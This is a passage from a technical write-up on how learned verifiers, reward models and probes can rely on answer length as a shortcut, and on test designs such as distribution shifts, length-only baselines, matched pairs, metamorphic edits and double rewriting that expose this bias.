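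The choice of step labels may also affect how strong the preference is. In one experiment, two verifiers each picked the best of 16 solutions to a problem, half of them artificially lengthened. The problems came from two benchmarks and the solutions from three models. Before any correction, the verifier trained on human labels picked longer solutions on average than the one trained on automatic labels in all six combinations of model and benchmark. For solutions by Llama-3-70B to the harder problems, the average lengths were 556 and 459. The two verifiers come from different developers, so they may differ in more than their labels.

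In this experiment, each solution received the score of its lowest-scoring step. Lengthening that step would tend to raise the solution's score, while splitting the same argument into more steps would give the verifier more chances to assign a low score. A process verifier can therefore favour both long steps and solutions with few steps.

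## Why a held-out test misses the bias and a change of distribution exposes it

A held-out test can't reveal a shortcut that works as well on the test examples as it did in training. Developers usually pick the test examples at random from the same data as the training examples, so length and correctness are linked in the same way in both. In the running example, 80% of short answers and 40% of long ones are correct. A random tenth of that data will have roughly the same percentages, so a scorer that uses only length will again be right about 70% of the time, with an AUROC of about 0.71.

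Adding held-out answers makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't expose the bias. The measured accuracy will usually be within 9 points of 70% with 100 answers and within 1 point with 10,000. Held-out tests are good at catching memorisation, but the length-only scorer has learned a real pattern in its data source without memorising anything.

Now suppose people use the scorer on harder problems, where 30% of short answers and 60% of long ones are correct. (Perhaps the short answers there are mostly guesses.) With 500 of each, the counts are:

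| | Short: correct / incorrect | Long: correct / incorrect | "Short means correct" is right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training source | 400 / 100 | 200 / 300 | 70% | 0.71 |
| Harder problems | 150 / 350 | 300 / 200 | 35% | 0.35 |

On the harder problems, the rule is right about only the 150 correct short answers and the 200 incorrect long ones. If we draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random, the correct one is shorter in 12% of draws and longer in 42%, and the rest are ties.

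A real scorer probably uses some of the content too, but relying on length can still make it perform worse. The scorer in the earlier logistic model, whose length feature matched 80% of the labels, has an AUROC of 0.86 on held-out data. If length matches only half the labels on a new source and the content feature works as well as before, the AUROC falls to 0.60. The content feature alone would give 0.70 on both sources, so using length raises the AUROC by 0.16 on the held-out test and lowers it by 0.10 on the new source.

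### What to change and what to hold out

A new source exposes the shortcut only if length predicts correctness differently there. Several kinds of change can do this:

| Change | Why the link may differ |
|---|---|
| New generator | Models differ in how much they write and in how much longer their wrong answers are |
| Harder questions | Correct solutions may need more steps, and short answers may be guesses |
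| Longer outputs | The scorer has few or no training examples at these lengths |
| New subject | Length may follow errors in maths but not in other tasks |
| Later date | New models, new questions and new labelling rules tend to arrive together |

Generators can differ greatly in output length. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports average output lengths for several open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Google's Gemma-3-27B averaged 771 tokens and the Allen Institute's Olmo-3-Think-7B averaged 6,105. A scorer that learned what counts as "long" from Gemma's answers would treat nearly all of Olmo's answers as long.

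How developers split the data also matters. If they sample several answers per question and split the answers at random, most test questions will also appear in training. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) includes such a split for comparison, in which 97.6% of the validation answers shared a problem with a training answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports that this kind of leak inflated the results of an earlier paper on the same model.

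Splitting by question fixes the leak, but the verifier can still use the length shortcut because the test questions come from the same collection and the same model writes the answers. To test a verifier on a new generator, developers have to keep all of that generator's answers out of training and out of the data they use to choose a cut-off or decide when to stop training. With four generators, they can train four verifiers, leaving out a different generator's answers each time, and test each verifier on the answers left out.

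It also helps to change one thing at a time, for instance by having the new generator answer the old questions and the old generator answer the new ones. Changing everything at once gives a more realistic estimate of performance, but if performance drops, the developers won't know which change caused it.

### The length-only baseline

A length-only baseline can score each output by minus its number of tokens. We calculate its AUROC with the same outputs and labels that we use for the verifier. We have to decide from the training source whether shorter or longer outputs score higher. If we picked the better direction after looking at the harder problems, the baseline's AUROC on them would be 0.65 instead of 0.35.

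On a held-out test, a length-only baseline shows how much of the verifier's result length could explain. If the verifier has an AUROC of 0.85 and length alone gets 0.84, the test provides little evidence that the verifier can judge content. The similar scores don't prove that the verifier uses length, since two scorers can reach the same AUROC in different ways. The same baseline on a new source shows whether that test could expose the shortcut. If length alone still gets 0.80 there, a verifier that relies on length will also score well.

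We can also subtract from each score the average score of outputs of that length, then recompute the AUROC. In the running example, this gives the length-only scorer zero for every answer and an AUROC of 0.5. A perfect scorer still ranks every correct answer first. Althoubi applied a version of this method to a count of hedging words, such as "maybe" and "wait", in answers by Qwen3-8B. The count predicted errors on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after the adjustment, so it had predicted errors only because it tracked length.

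The same study provides length-only baselines for eight models, counting two Qwen3 models twice because it tested them with reasoning on and off. Each model answered each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times, and a program graded the answers by exact match. The table compares MATH-500 with the other four benchmarks pooled. Its last column gives the fall for agreement, a different signal based on how often a model's eight answers to a question match.

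| Model | Length, MATH-500 | Length, other four | Fall for length | Fall for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.929 | 0.709 | 0.220 | 0.167 |
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | 0.897 | 0.736 | 0.161 | 0.100 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.893 | 0.713 | 0.180 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0.868 | 0.739 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.865 | 0.754 | 0.111 | 0.113 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | 0.857 | 0.778 | 0.079 | −0.007 |
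| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.854 | 0.727 | 0.127 | 0.094 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.111 | 0.114 |

On MATH-500, a verifier for any of these models would need an AUROC well above 0.84 before its result was much evidence that it understood mathematics. Gemma-3-27B has the highest length baseline despite having had no reasoning training, so the link between length and correctness isn't limited to models that write long chains of reasoning. On the other benchmarks, AUROC fell more for length than for agreement and two other signals in six of the eight models, and length practically tied for the largest drop in the other two.

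Even so, length still had an AUROC of at least 0.71 on the pooled benchmarks. Two of the four are competition maths sets with open answers, and two are multiple-choice tests. Length had AUROCs from 0.757 to 0.965 on the open-ended maths sets, including MATH-500, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on the multiple-choice tests. The 0.965 came from AMC, a maths competition that was not part of the fitting data, so the shortcut would still work if a developer tested a maths verifier only on AMC, even though the source was new. The format of the answers seems to matter more here than the change of competition.

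None of these figures is below 0.5, so the changes weakened the link but did not reverse it, unlike the change in the worked example. A natural change of source can miss a brevity bias for the same reason a held-out test does, so researchers also edit answers to change their length without changing their correctness.

### Probes that do and do not beat length

The clearest comparisons with length come from probes, which are small models trained to predict correctness from the internal activations of the model that writes the answer. Like learned verifiers, probes train on correctness labels, often with the same loss, and can learn to rely on length. But a verifier usually reads the finished text with its own network, so results for probes are only indirect evidence about verifiers.

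Subhnil and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a solution was correct, using 144,000 solutions from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text instead of activations, among them the number and average length of sentences, got 0.78 and 0.77. Before evaluating the probes, the researchers had decided to require a lead of at least 0.05 as evidence that a probe used information in the activations, and neither probe met that threshold. But the probes measured more than length, because their AUROC was still about 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger after the researchers removed what solution length, difficulty and three other variables could predict.

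They also tried to locate the step at which a solution fails, after which the model almost never recovers. For this task, the length rule picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through the solution. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step 46.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for probes trained on this task, and none of the ten probes beat it. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings, so the probes had probably learned a little more than length. The failing steps are noisy estimates from a few sampled continuations, which may have limited the probes' accuracy.

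*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reports a much larger advantage for probes. The probes read Qwen3-8B's activations after the first few tokens of its reasoning on 1,500 MATH problems. After eight tokens, the best baseline, which combined the length so far with the model's uncertainty about the next token, had an AUROC of 0.59. The probe's AUROC was more than 0.21 higher, and after 32 tokens its lead was 0.39.

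This comparison is an easier test for the probe than it looks. After every solution is cut to eight tokens, the pieces have practically the same length, so their length can't predict anything. The length of the finished solution might have predicted a lot. David stopped generation at 512 tokens, and 566 solutions reached that limit. His accuracy figures imply that about 621 of the 1,500 answers were wrong, so solutions that ran out of tokens may account for most of the errors.

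Difficulty could also explain much of the probe's success. The model solved 85.1% of the easy half of the problems and 32.1% of the hard half, so predicting correctness only from which half a problem is in gives an AUROC of 0.77. The probe reached 0.84 after four tokens. Within the two halves, it reached 0.77 and 0.72, which suggests that it had learned more than the easy/hard distinction, although difficulty also varies within each half.

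Kirin controlled for difficulty more directly, using logic puzzles and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers several times per token. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. On a second set of 1,164 questions, however, token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. Better evidence for the probe comes from comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K.

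Kirin also fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the text of the same 48 tokens, which makes it a learned verifier for unfinished answers. It did about as well as the probe, so the text contained much of the information the probe used. Neither could succeed by measuring length, since all the pieces were 48 tokens long, but a verifier of finished answers could, because their lengths vary.

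### The same comparison for trained scorers

Singhal and colleagues studied three reward models that favoured long answers rather than short ones, but their figures can still be used to compare each model with a rule based only on length. Guessing gets 50% of pairs right. Always choosing the longer answer would beat guessing by 6 to 13 points on the training pairs, and the reward models beat it by 12 to 30 points on the evaluation pairs. For each model, length alone could account for between 44% and 50% of the gain over guessing.

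Althoubi fitted a linear scorer with six signals, including length and agreement, to correctness labels on MATH-500. Its AUROC was on average 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone across all five benchmarks, but no higher on average across the four it had not been fitted to. The version for Gemma-3-27B gave shortness its largest weight (0.54) and had the largest loss on the new benchmarks (0.039). The version for Qwen3-8B with reasoning on gave length almost no weight and gained 0.028. This is what one would expect if reliance on length made the scorer transfer less well, but there were only eight fits, and the two Olmo versions also gained despite moderate weights on shortness.

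A change of generator can also make a fixed score cut-off unreliable while barely affecting the ranking. When Althoubi fitted the scorer on the Gemma models and applied it to the Olmo models, its AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.870 for a scorer fitted on Olmo. But its predicted probabilities were off by an average of 0.34, compared with 0.10 for the Olmo scorer, so the same cut-off would give very different results with the two scorers.

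For full-sized verifiers, the most direct test of a change of source comes from software agents. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a verifier on 4,238 agent runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks with unit tests. They tested it on runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from SWE-bench, a separate benchmark of the same kind, and the AUROC was 0.59. On 148 tasks where some of the eight attempts succeeded and others failed, the attempt with the highest score succeeded 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for an attempt chosen at random.

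The two results are compatible because the AUROC pools runs from different tasks, while selection compares attempts at the same task. Accuracy-like measures did not reveal the problem at all. The verifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, about what it would get by labeling every run a success.

On sessions with real users, the same verifier did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.48 and 0.45. This result is harder to interpret because the labels also changed. In SWE-Gym, success meant passing the tests, but in these sessions it meant that someone merged the code or that the code survived in the final version.

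Wang and colleagues also trained a verifier on whether real users kept the agent's code. When it picked the best of four attempts, it did 7.0 points better than random choice on Sonnet's runs but 8.1 points worse on Opus's. When they trained the verifier to also predict 24 other features of each run, such as insufficient testing, it beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's runs and 2.6 on Opus's. They conclude that the first verifier relied on cues specific to one model. These differences are small, since 8.1 points on at most 148 tasks is about a dozen tasks.

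Run length is an obvious candidate for such a cue, because failed runs are probably longer and models differ in how many steps they take. One could check this by computing the length-only AUROC separately for Sonnet's and Opus's runs. If length predicted success for Sonnet but not for Opus, and the verifier's scores followed length for both, length would be a likely cause of the difference.

### When the new task is just harder

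A verifier can also do worse on a new source because correctness there is harder to judge. Li and colleagues found that trained verifiers reading complete responses were right 80–83% of the time in maths and 95–96% in chemistry. We can't tell from the accuracies alone whether the maths answers are harder to compare with the reference or the verifiers use a shortcut that works better in chemistry.

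One control is to train a second verifier of the same kind on the new source. If it reaches an AUROC of 0.85 where the original gets 0.60, the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the original's low score. If both get 0.60, difficulty is the simpler explanation. The second verifier may learn a shortcut of its own, so its AUROC also needs to be compared with that of a length-only baseline.

The kinds of error provide another check. On the harder problems in the worked example, all 650 of the length-only rule's errors favour short answers. It accepts 350 incorrect short answers and rejects 300 correct long ones. A verifier that simply struggled with the mathematics would also reject correct short answers and accept incorrect long ones.

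Developers can also resample the new test set to restore the old link between length and correctness. From the 1,000 answers to harder problems, they could draw 180 short answers, 144 of them correct, and 180 long answers, 72 of them correct. Short answers are then correct 80% of the time and long answers 40%, as before, and the length-only rule is right 70% of the time, even though the problems are no easier. If a verifier's accuracy recovers on this sample, the changed link probably caused the fall. If its accuracy stays low, length is unlikely to be the main cause.

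Multiple-choice tests need an extra adjustment, because lucky guesses limit how well some signals can do. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $K$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. With accuracy $a$ and a chance $c$ of guessing right,

$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUROC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}.$$

The second formula gives full credit for answers the model knew and half credit for lucky guesses, because they look the same as unlucky ones. Althoubi applies it to Gemma-3-12B, which got 38.6% of the four-option questions right in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. It would then have known 18% of the answers, and the limit would be 0.735. Part of the length baseline's fall on multiple-choice tests may therefore be unrelated to length. This limit applies to signals such as length and confidence, but a verifier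 that can work out the right answer itself can exceed it.

### When the labels share the bias

All these tests assume that the labels are right. If the language model or automatic metric that grades the answers favours short ones, a scorer with the same preference scores higher for reproducing the grader's mistakes. Andrea Santilli and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025). As Althoubi recounts, they used the number of tokens as a confidence measure. It looked competitive when the grader was ROUGE-L or BERTScore, which measure an answer's similarity to a reference text, but came last with a grader that did not depend on length.

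Suppose that 60% of answers are correct at every length, with 500 short and 500 long answers. A biased judge accepts half of the incorrect short answers and rejects a third of the correct long ones. It then marks 80% of the short answers and 40% of the long ones as correct, the same percentages as in the running example, although length has no connection with correctness. Here is how three scorers do against the true labels and against the judge's:

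| Scorer | AUROC, true labels | AUROC, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Content only, right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The length-only scorer does better against the judge's labels than a scorer that is right 80% of the time, and the perfect scorer does only slightly better than the length-only one. Testing on a new source doesn't expose the bias if the same judge labels that source too, because the judge's preference will create a similar link between length and label there.

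Althoubi argues that exact matching avoids the problem because the grader ignores length. This is mostly right, but a token limit can still cause long answers to be cut off and marked wrong. On the AIME competition problems, 11.4% of Olmo-3-Think-7B's answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens and 29.2% were wrong, so cut-off answers could make up as much as 39% of the errors. On MATH-500, fewer than 0.1% of Gemma-3-27B's answers reached the token limit and 9.9% were wrong, so cut-off answers can't explain its high length baseline.

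Kirin found a more serious case. In the original GSM8K test, three length features predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687. In a rerun on 600 other problems, 60.6% of answers counted as correct with the original limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the grader could read were correct. Many of the "wrong" answers had evidently been cut off by the token limit, and the length features may have been predicting the cutoff.

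People can check a judge for this bias by carefully regrading a sample of short answers and a sample of long ones. They need to count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately. The judge in the example has a 20% error rate at both lengths, but its errors are 100 wrong acceptances among the 500 short answers and 100 wrong rejections among the 500 long ones.

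## Tests that vary length and correctness separately

Test data from a new source differs from the training data in many ways besides length, so a verifier's poor results on it don't show that length is the cause. To show that, we need a test set in which short and long answers are correct equally often and differ in little else.

### Four cells instead of one average

The simplest design sorts answers by length and correctness. We sample, say, 50 answers to each question, grade them with a check that ignores length, and split them at the question's median length. We then keep the questions that have at least one short correct, short incorrect, long correct, and long incorrect answer, and draw one of each. This way, differences in difficulty between questions can't make one kind of answer look worse.

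Reporting accuracy for each cell separately matters because an average depends on how many answers fall in each. Here is an invented verifier on the running example's training source:

| | Correct answers it accepts | Incorrect answers it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% of 400 | 60% of 100 |
| Long | 65% of 200 | 96% of 300 |

The verifier is right 86% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time on its worst combination of length and correctness. If the four combinations had equal numbers of outputs, its average would be 79%. It is weak on long correct outputs and short incorrect ones, where preferring short outputs leads to the wrong verdict.

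The accuracy of the worst cell is reliable only if each cell has enough answers. If the true accuracy is 80% in all four cells and each has 50 answers, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 74% by chance alone.

Reward models trained on preference pairs usually have no score cut-off for "correct", so we pair each correct answer with each incorrect answer to the same question and count how often the correct one scores higher. The pairs again fall into four cells, because each answer can be short or long. A model biased toward brevity should do worst when the correct answer is long and the incorrect one is short.

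### Matched-length pairs

In a matched pair, a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question have nearly the same length, for instance within 5%. A scorer that uses only length gets about half of these pairs right, so a verifier that picks the correct answer in 75% of them can judge content to some degree. If the same verifier is right in 88% of pairs where the correct answer is much shorter and 58% of pairs where it is much longer, its accuracy also varies with length.

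When wrong answers are thousands of tokens longer than right ones, as they are for some reasoning models, few pairs can be matched on length, and the wrong answers in those pairs are unusual. They may contain a quick, confident mistake, while the typical long wrong answer rambles. Matching on length also doesn't remove other cues, such as the number of steps or the amount of hedging.

### Changing the length of one answer

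Editing an answer gives it a partner of a different length and the same correctness, known as a counterfactual pair. The edits need some care:

- Padding adds material that a correct answer doesn't need, such as a restatement of the question or a line of arithmetic that the writer skipped. We should grade the padded answer again, because added detail can contain new mistakes.
- Compressing removes material. Cutting a step from a proof can make it worse, so the safest cuts are redundant ones, such as a second method that follows a finished solution.
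- Concatenating joins several correct answers and asks whether the whole is correct. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used this method on translations.

False alarms add up in joined text, as they may have done for the Gemini translation judges, so we should compare a verifier's verdict on five joined answers with its verdicts on the same five separately. If it accepts all five separately 77% of the time but accepts the joined text only 60% of the time, joining has lowered the acceptance rate by 17 percentage points more than accumulated false alarms explain.

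Editing incorrect answers is also useful because a brevity bias should lower the scores of both correct and incorrect answers as they get longer. If padding lowers only the scores of correct answers, it may have introduced errors.

A test that lengthens incorrect answers must also set how many errors the longer versions contain. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) plants factual or safety errors in responses of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, at a rate of one per 1,000 tokens. This keeps the density of errors constant, but the total rises with length, so a scorer that counts errors would reasonably give longer responses lower scores. The test excludes reasoning tasks because a planted error would disrupt the steps around it. One false step makes a proof incorrect, so for proofs it makes more sense to keep a single error in both the short and long versions. The error may be harder to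 find in the longer version, but that would lead a verifier to accept more long incorrect proofs, whereas a brevity bias would lead it to accept fewer.

### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test changes an answer in a way that can't affect its correctness and checks that the verdict stays the same. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) applies fixed rules to reference answers known to be correct. Some rules rewrite an answer into an equivalent form, and others change its meaning. The verifier is wrong if it rejects an equivalent form or accepts an answer whose meaning has changed, so nobody has to grade the rewritten answers.

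Xin applied 43 such rules to 4,990 reference answers in mathematics and collected 307,420 verdicts from four widely used checking programs. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent forms. The range is partly due to differences in the tests, because Xin scored each program only on the kinds of change it is supposed to handle. In the default configuration of one program, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures, and adding a full stop alone could turn an acceptance into a rejection. Another program allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one from 10,000 upwards, a threshold that an average error rate would have hidden.

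All four programs are what *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls answer checkers, which extract a final answer and compare it with a reference by rules. They have no training labels from which to learn a length preference, but the same procedure works for a learned verifier that reads whole solutions. A short program can make edits like these:

| Edit | Length | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
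| Copy the question above the solution | Longer | Stay the same |
| Write out a skipped line of arithmetic | Longer | Stay the same |
| Rename the variable x to t throughout | Same | Stay the same |
| Add 1 to a correct final answer | Same | Change to "incorrect" |

A learned verifier may change its verdict after almost any edit, so renaming a variable serves as a control. Suppose renaming flips 4% of verdicts, equally often in each direction, while copying the question flips 11%, nearly all from "correct" to "incorrect". Copying has a larger effect, and mostly in one direction, which suggests that the added text matters. Since the scores are continuous, we should also report the average change in score, which can reveal a preference too small to flip many verdicts.

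Xin also counts failures to return a verdict separately from rejections. One program gave no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent forms but accepted all the rest. A learned verifier has a similar problem when an answer exceeds its maximum input length and the software cuts off the end, which may contain the final result. Low scores for such answers come from the set-up, so we should count them separately from a learned brevity bias.

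### Rewriting twice to cancel side effects

Fixed rules can make only simple edits, so researchers often ask a language model to lengthen or shorten an answer, but language models tend to change other things too. When Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark *RM-Bench*, they asked GPT-4o to remove the Markdown formatting from answers without altering the content. The correct answers to maths problems shrank from an average of 720 tokens to 500, and those to safety prompts from 385 to 172. Asterisks and heading marks are very unlikely to have made up more than half of the safety answers, so GPT-4o probably cut content as well.

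Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for such side effects by rewriting each answer twice. For length, we label each original answer $w=1$ if it is long and $w=0$ if it is short. Let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ to be long and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ a rewrite to be short. For answer $i$, the estimated effect of being long is

$$\hat\delta_i = \begin{cases} r_\theta\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - r_\theta\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 1,\\[4pt] r_\theta\big(x_i, \text{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - r_\theta\big(x_i, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 0, \end{cases}$$

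and the overall estimate is the average of $\hat\delta_i$ over all answers. The original answer's score doesn't appear in the formula. Both scores come from text that the language model has rewritten, so its usual side effects are present in both and cancel.

Suppose a scorer takes off 0.3 for length and adds 0.5 for tidier prose, and the rewriter always tidies the prose:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
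| Short original | 2.0 |
| Long rewrite | 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2 |
| Short rewrite of the long rewrite | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 |

Comparing the long rewrite with the original gives +0.2, which looks like a verbosity bias. Comparing the two rewrites gives −0.3, the true effect. If the original were long, comparing it with a short rewrite would give −0.8. The two errors cancel if half of the originals are short and half are long, so a single rewrite is most misleading when all the originals have the same length. In their GSM8K test, Fein and colleagues only lengthened answers, so their results include any side effects of the rewriting. Shortening the verbose answers again with the same model would show how large those effects were.

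Reber and colleagues checked their method in cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated how much the first letter affected a reward model's scores. The true effect should be close to zero. GPT-4o fixed the typos while rewriting, which raised the scores, so the estimate from a single rewrite moved away from zero as they added more typos. The estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero. They also estimated the effect of length on a sentiment classifier while making long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. Directly comparing long and short reviews gave an estimate that closely followed that correlation. The estimate drifted only slightly with a single rewrite and stayed steady with two.

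The method also gave much smaller length effects than plain comparisons did for several leading chat reward models of the time. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how people measured it. Their finding is about a preference for long answers, but a plain comparison could exaggerate a brevity bias in the same way.

The proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the rewrite's side effects don't depend on its direction, and that they add to the score without interacting with the feature under study. The first assumption may not hold for length. Shortening an answer discards detail, and when the model lengthens it again, it has to invent detail that may be wrong. We should therefore grade every version, drop the sets in which correctness changed, and report how many we dropped.

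*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also compares two rewrites with the same content and different lengths, using 300 preference pairs from RewardBench 2. Two rewrites made directly from the original are easier to reason about than a chain of rewrites, but comparing them cancels the side effects of rewriting only if the "short" and "long" instructions cause the same ones.

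### An example with 200 pairs

Suppose we have 100 questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and a short and a long version of both. This gives 400 answers and 200 pairs that differ in length but not in correctness. Here are invented results for one scorer:

| | Average score, short | Average score, long | Shorter version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 2.4 | 1.9 | 66 of 100 |
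| Incorrect answers | 0.9 | 0.6 | 58 of 100 |

The shorter version wins 124 of 200 comparisons, a rate of $\hat p = 0.62$. The Wilson interval, which Xin also uses, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs from 55% to 68%. A scorer with no length preference would have a rate of 50%, which is outside the interval. The formula treats the 200 pairs as independent, but each question supplies two of them. If we average the two results for each question and calculate the interval from the 100 averages, it widens slightly, running from 55% to 69%. The difference could be large in a test with many versions of a few questions.

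The win rate doesn't tell us how much length matters compared with correctness. For that we can fit the regression

$$r_{qc\ell} = \alpha_q + \beta c + \gamma \ell + \varepsilon_{qc\ell},$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer, $\ell$ is 1 for a long one, and $\alpha_q$ is a separate baseline for each question $q$. The baselines stop differences between questions, such as difficulty, from passing as a length effect. Because every question here has all four versions, we can read the coefficients off the table. Correctness is worth $\beta = 1.4$ points and length costs 0.4, so $\gamma = -0.4$. Making an answer long therefore cancels 29% of the benefit of being correct.

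To find the uncertainty in $\gamma$, we take the average difference between long and short versions within each question. If these 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.0, the standard error of $\gamma$ is 0.1 and its 95% interval is about −0.6 to −0.2. When lengths vary widely, the logarithm of the token count is a better measure of length than a short/long label.

A few questions with very large differences could produce that average, so we should also count the questions on which the shorter version wins. Suppose it wins both comparisons on 42 questions, neither on 18 and one of the two on 40. Without a length preference, we would expect the 60 questions with a consistent winner to split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 42 to 18 would occur about three times in 1,000.

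A test with 200 independent pairs has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. For the same chance of detecting a rate of 54%, like the one Zhang, Xu and colleagues found for MetricX, the test needs about 1,200 pairs.

### Benchmarks that separate substance from style

*RM-Bench* applies a larger version of the two-by-two design to reward models. It has 1,327 prompts in chat, code, maths and safety, each with a correct and an incorrect response in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed with Markdown. In one example, about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave a correct sentence about quantum superposition a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

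Each correct response is compared with each incorrect one, giving nine combinations of styles. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, "Normal" the three in which the styles match, and "Hard" the three in which the incorrect response is more elaborate. A scorer that looked only at length and preferred short responses would get close to 0% on Easy and 100% on Hard. Anyone who reports only Hard accuracy could therefore mistake a bias toward short responses for an ability to ignore style.

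Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reprint scores that the Skywork developers published for their own and other models. The table adds SOLAR, a chat model that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested in 2024:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, trained on the larger data set | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 4.1 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 |
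| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 21.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 35.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 |

Only SOLAR leans towards the plainer response. Wang, Donoway and Murfet produced a stronger preference for plainer responses when they reweighted a model's training pairs by length alone. In a single run, that model's accuracy was 46.3% on Easy and 72.0% on Hard.

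Here too, accuracy varied widely around the average. Before any reweighting, the same run's Hard accuracy was 42.0% overall, but 17.8% in maths and 96.7% on harmful prompts that the model should refuse.

The Skywork results seem to contradict those of Fein and colleagues, who found that the two Qwen-based models penalised longer correct answers. *RM-Bench* also varies Markdown, which may explain part of the difference. Its four combinations without Markdown would isolate length better. The two tests also edit responses in opposite directions. *RM-Bench* makes short responses by summarising detailed ones, which can remove useful steps, while Fein and colleagues made long answers by padding short ones. In both tests the models tended to favour the version closer to the original, perhaps because they reward a natural amount of detail or penalise traces of editing. Rewriting the answers twice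 in both tests would help distinguish these explanations.

RewardBench 2 is harder but doesn't deliberately vary length. Malik and colleagues report that most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing scores 25%. Questions in its Ties subset, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. A reward model gets credit there if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. The same rule could set how large a length effect to tolerate. The invented scorer above would pass on average, since its scores for long and short correct answers differ by 0.5, while its long correct answers score 1.0 higher than its short incorrect ones.

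Skywork-V2-Llama-8B has the highest RewardBench 2 score that Malik and colleagues list, at 84.1. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0 for its own system. On *RM-Bench*, that system scored 91.5 and the Skywork model scored 92.8. Neither benchmark has an obvious replacement yet, and *RM-OPD* (October 2026) still uses both.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use two newer tests of bias. One is JudgeBiasBench, published the same year, and the other is Arena-StyleConflict, which they built from users' votes on real chatbot answers. Their five uncorrected reward models scored between 44.6% and 60.0% on the Hard part of *RM-Bench*, and between 20.3% and 50.7% on Arena-StyleConflict. The model that scored 60.0% on *RM-Bench* Hard scored only 22.9% on Arena-StyleConflict, so a reward model can resist style in edited pairs and still follow it in natural ones. However, some of the models'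 disagreement with the votes may come from voters' mistakes, since votes don't check correctness.

### Untested features and traces of editing

These tests cover only the features someone has thought to vary. A verifier could pass every length test and still give lower scores to answers with hedging or unfamiliar notation. Automatic searches for surface patterns, like the one by Ravuru and Srivastava, can suggest more features to test, but they find only patterns generated by their language model.

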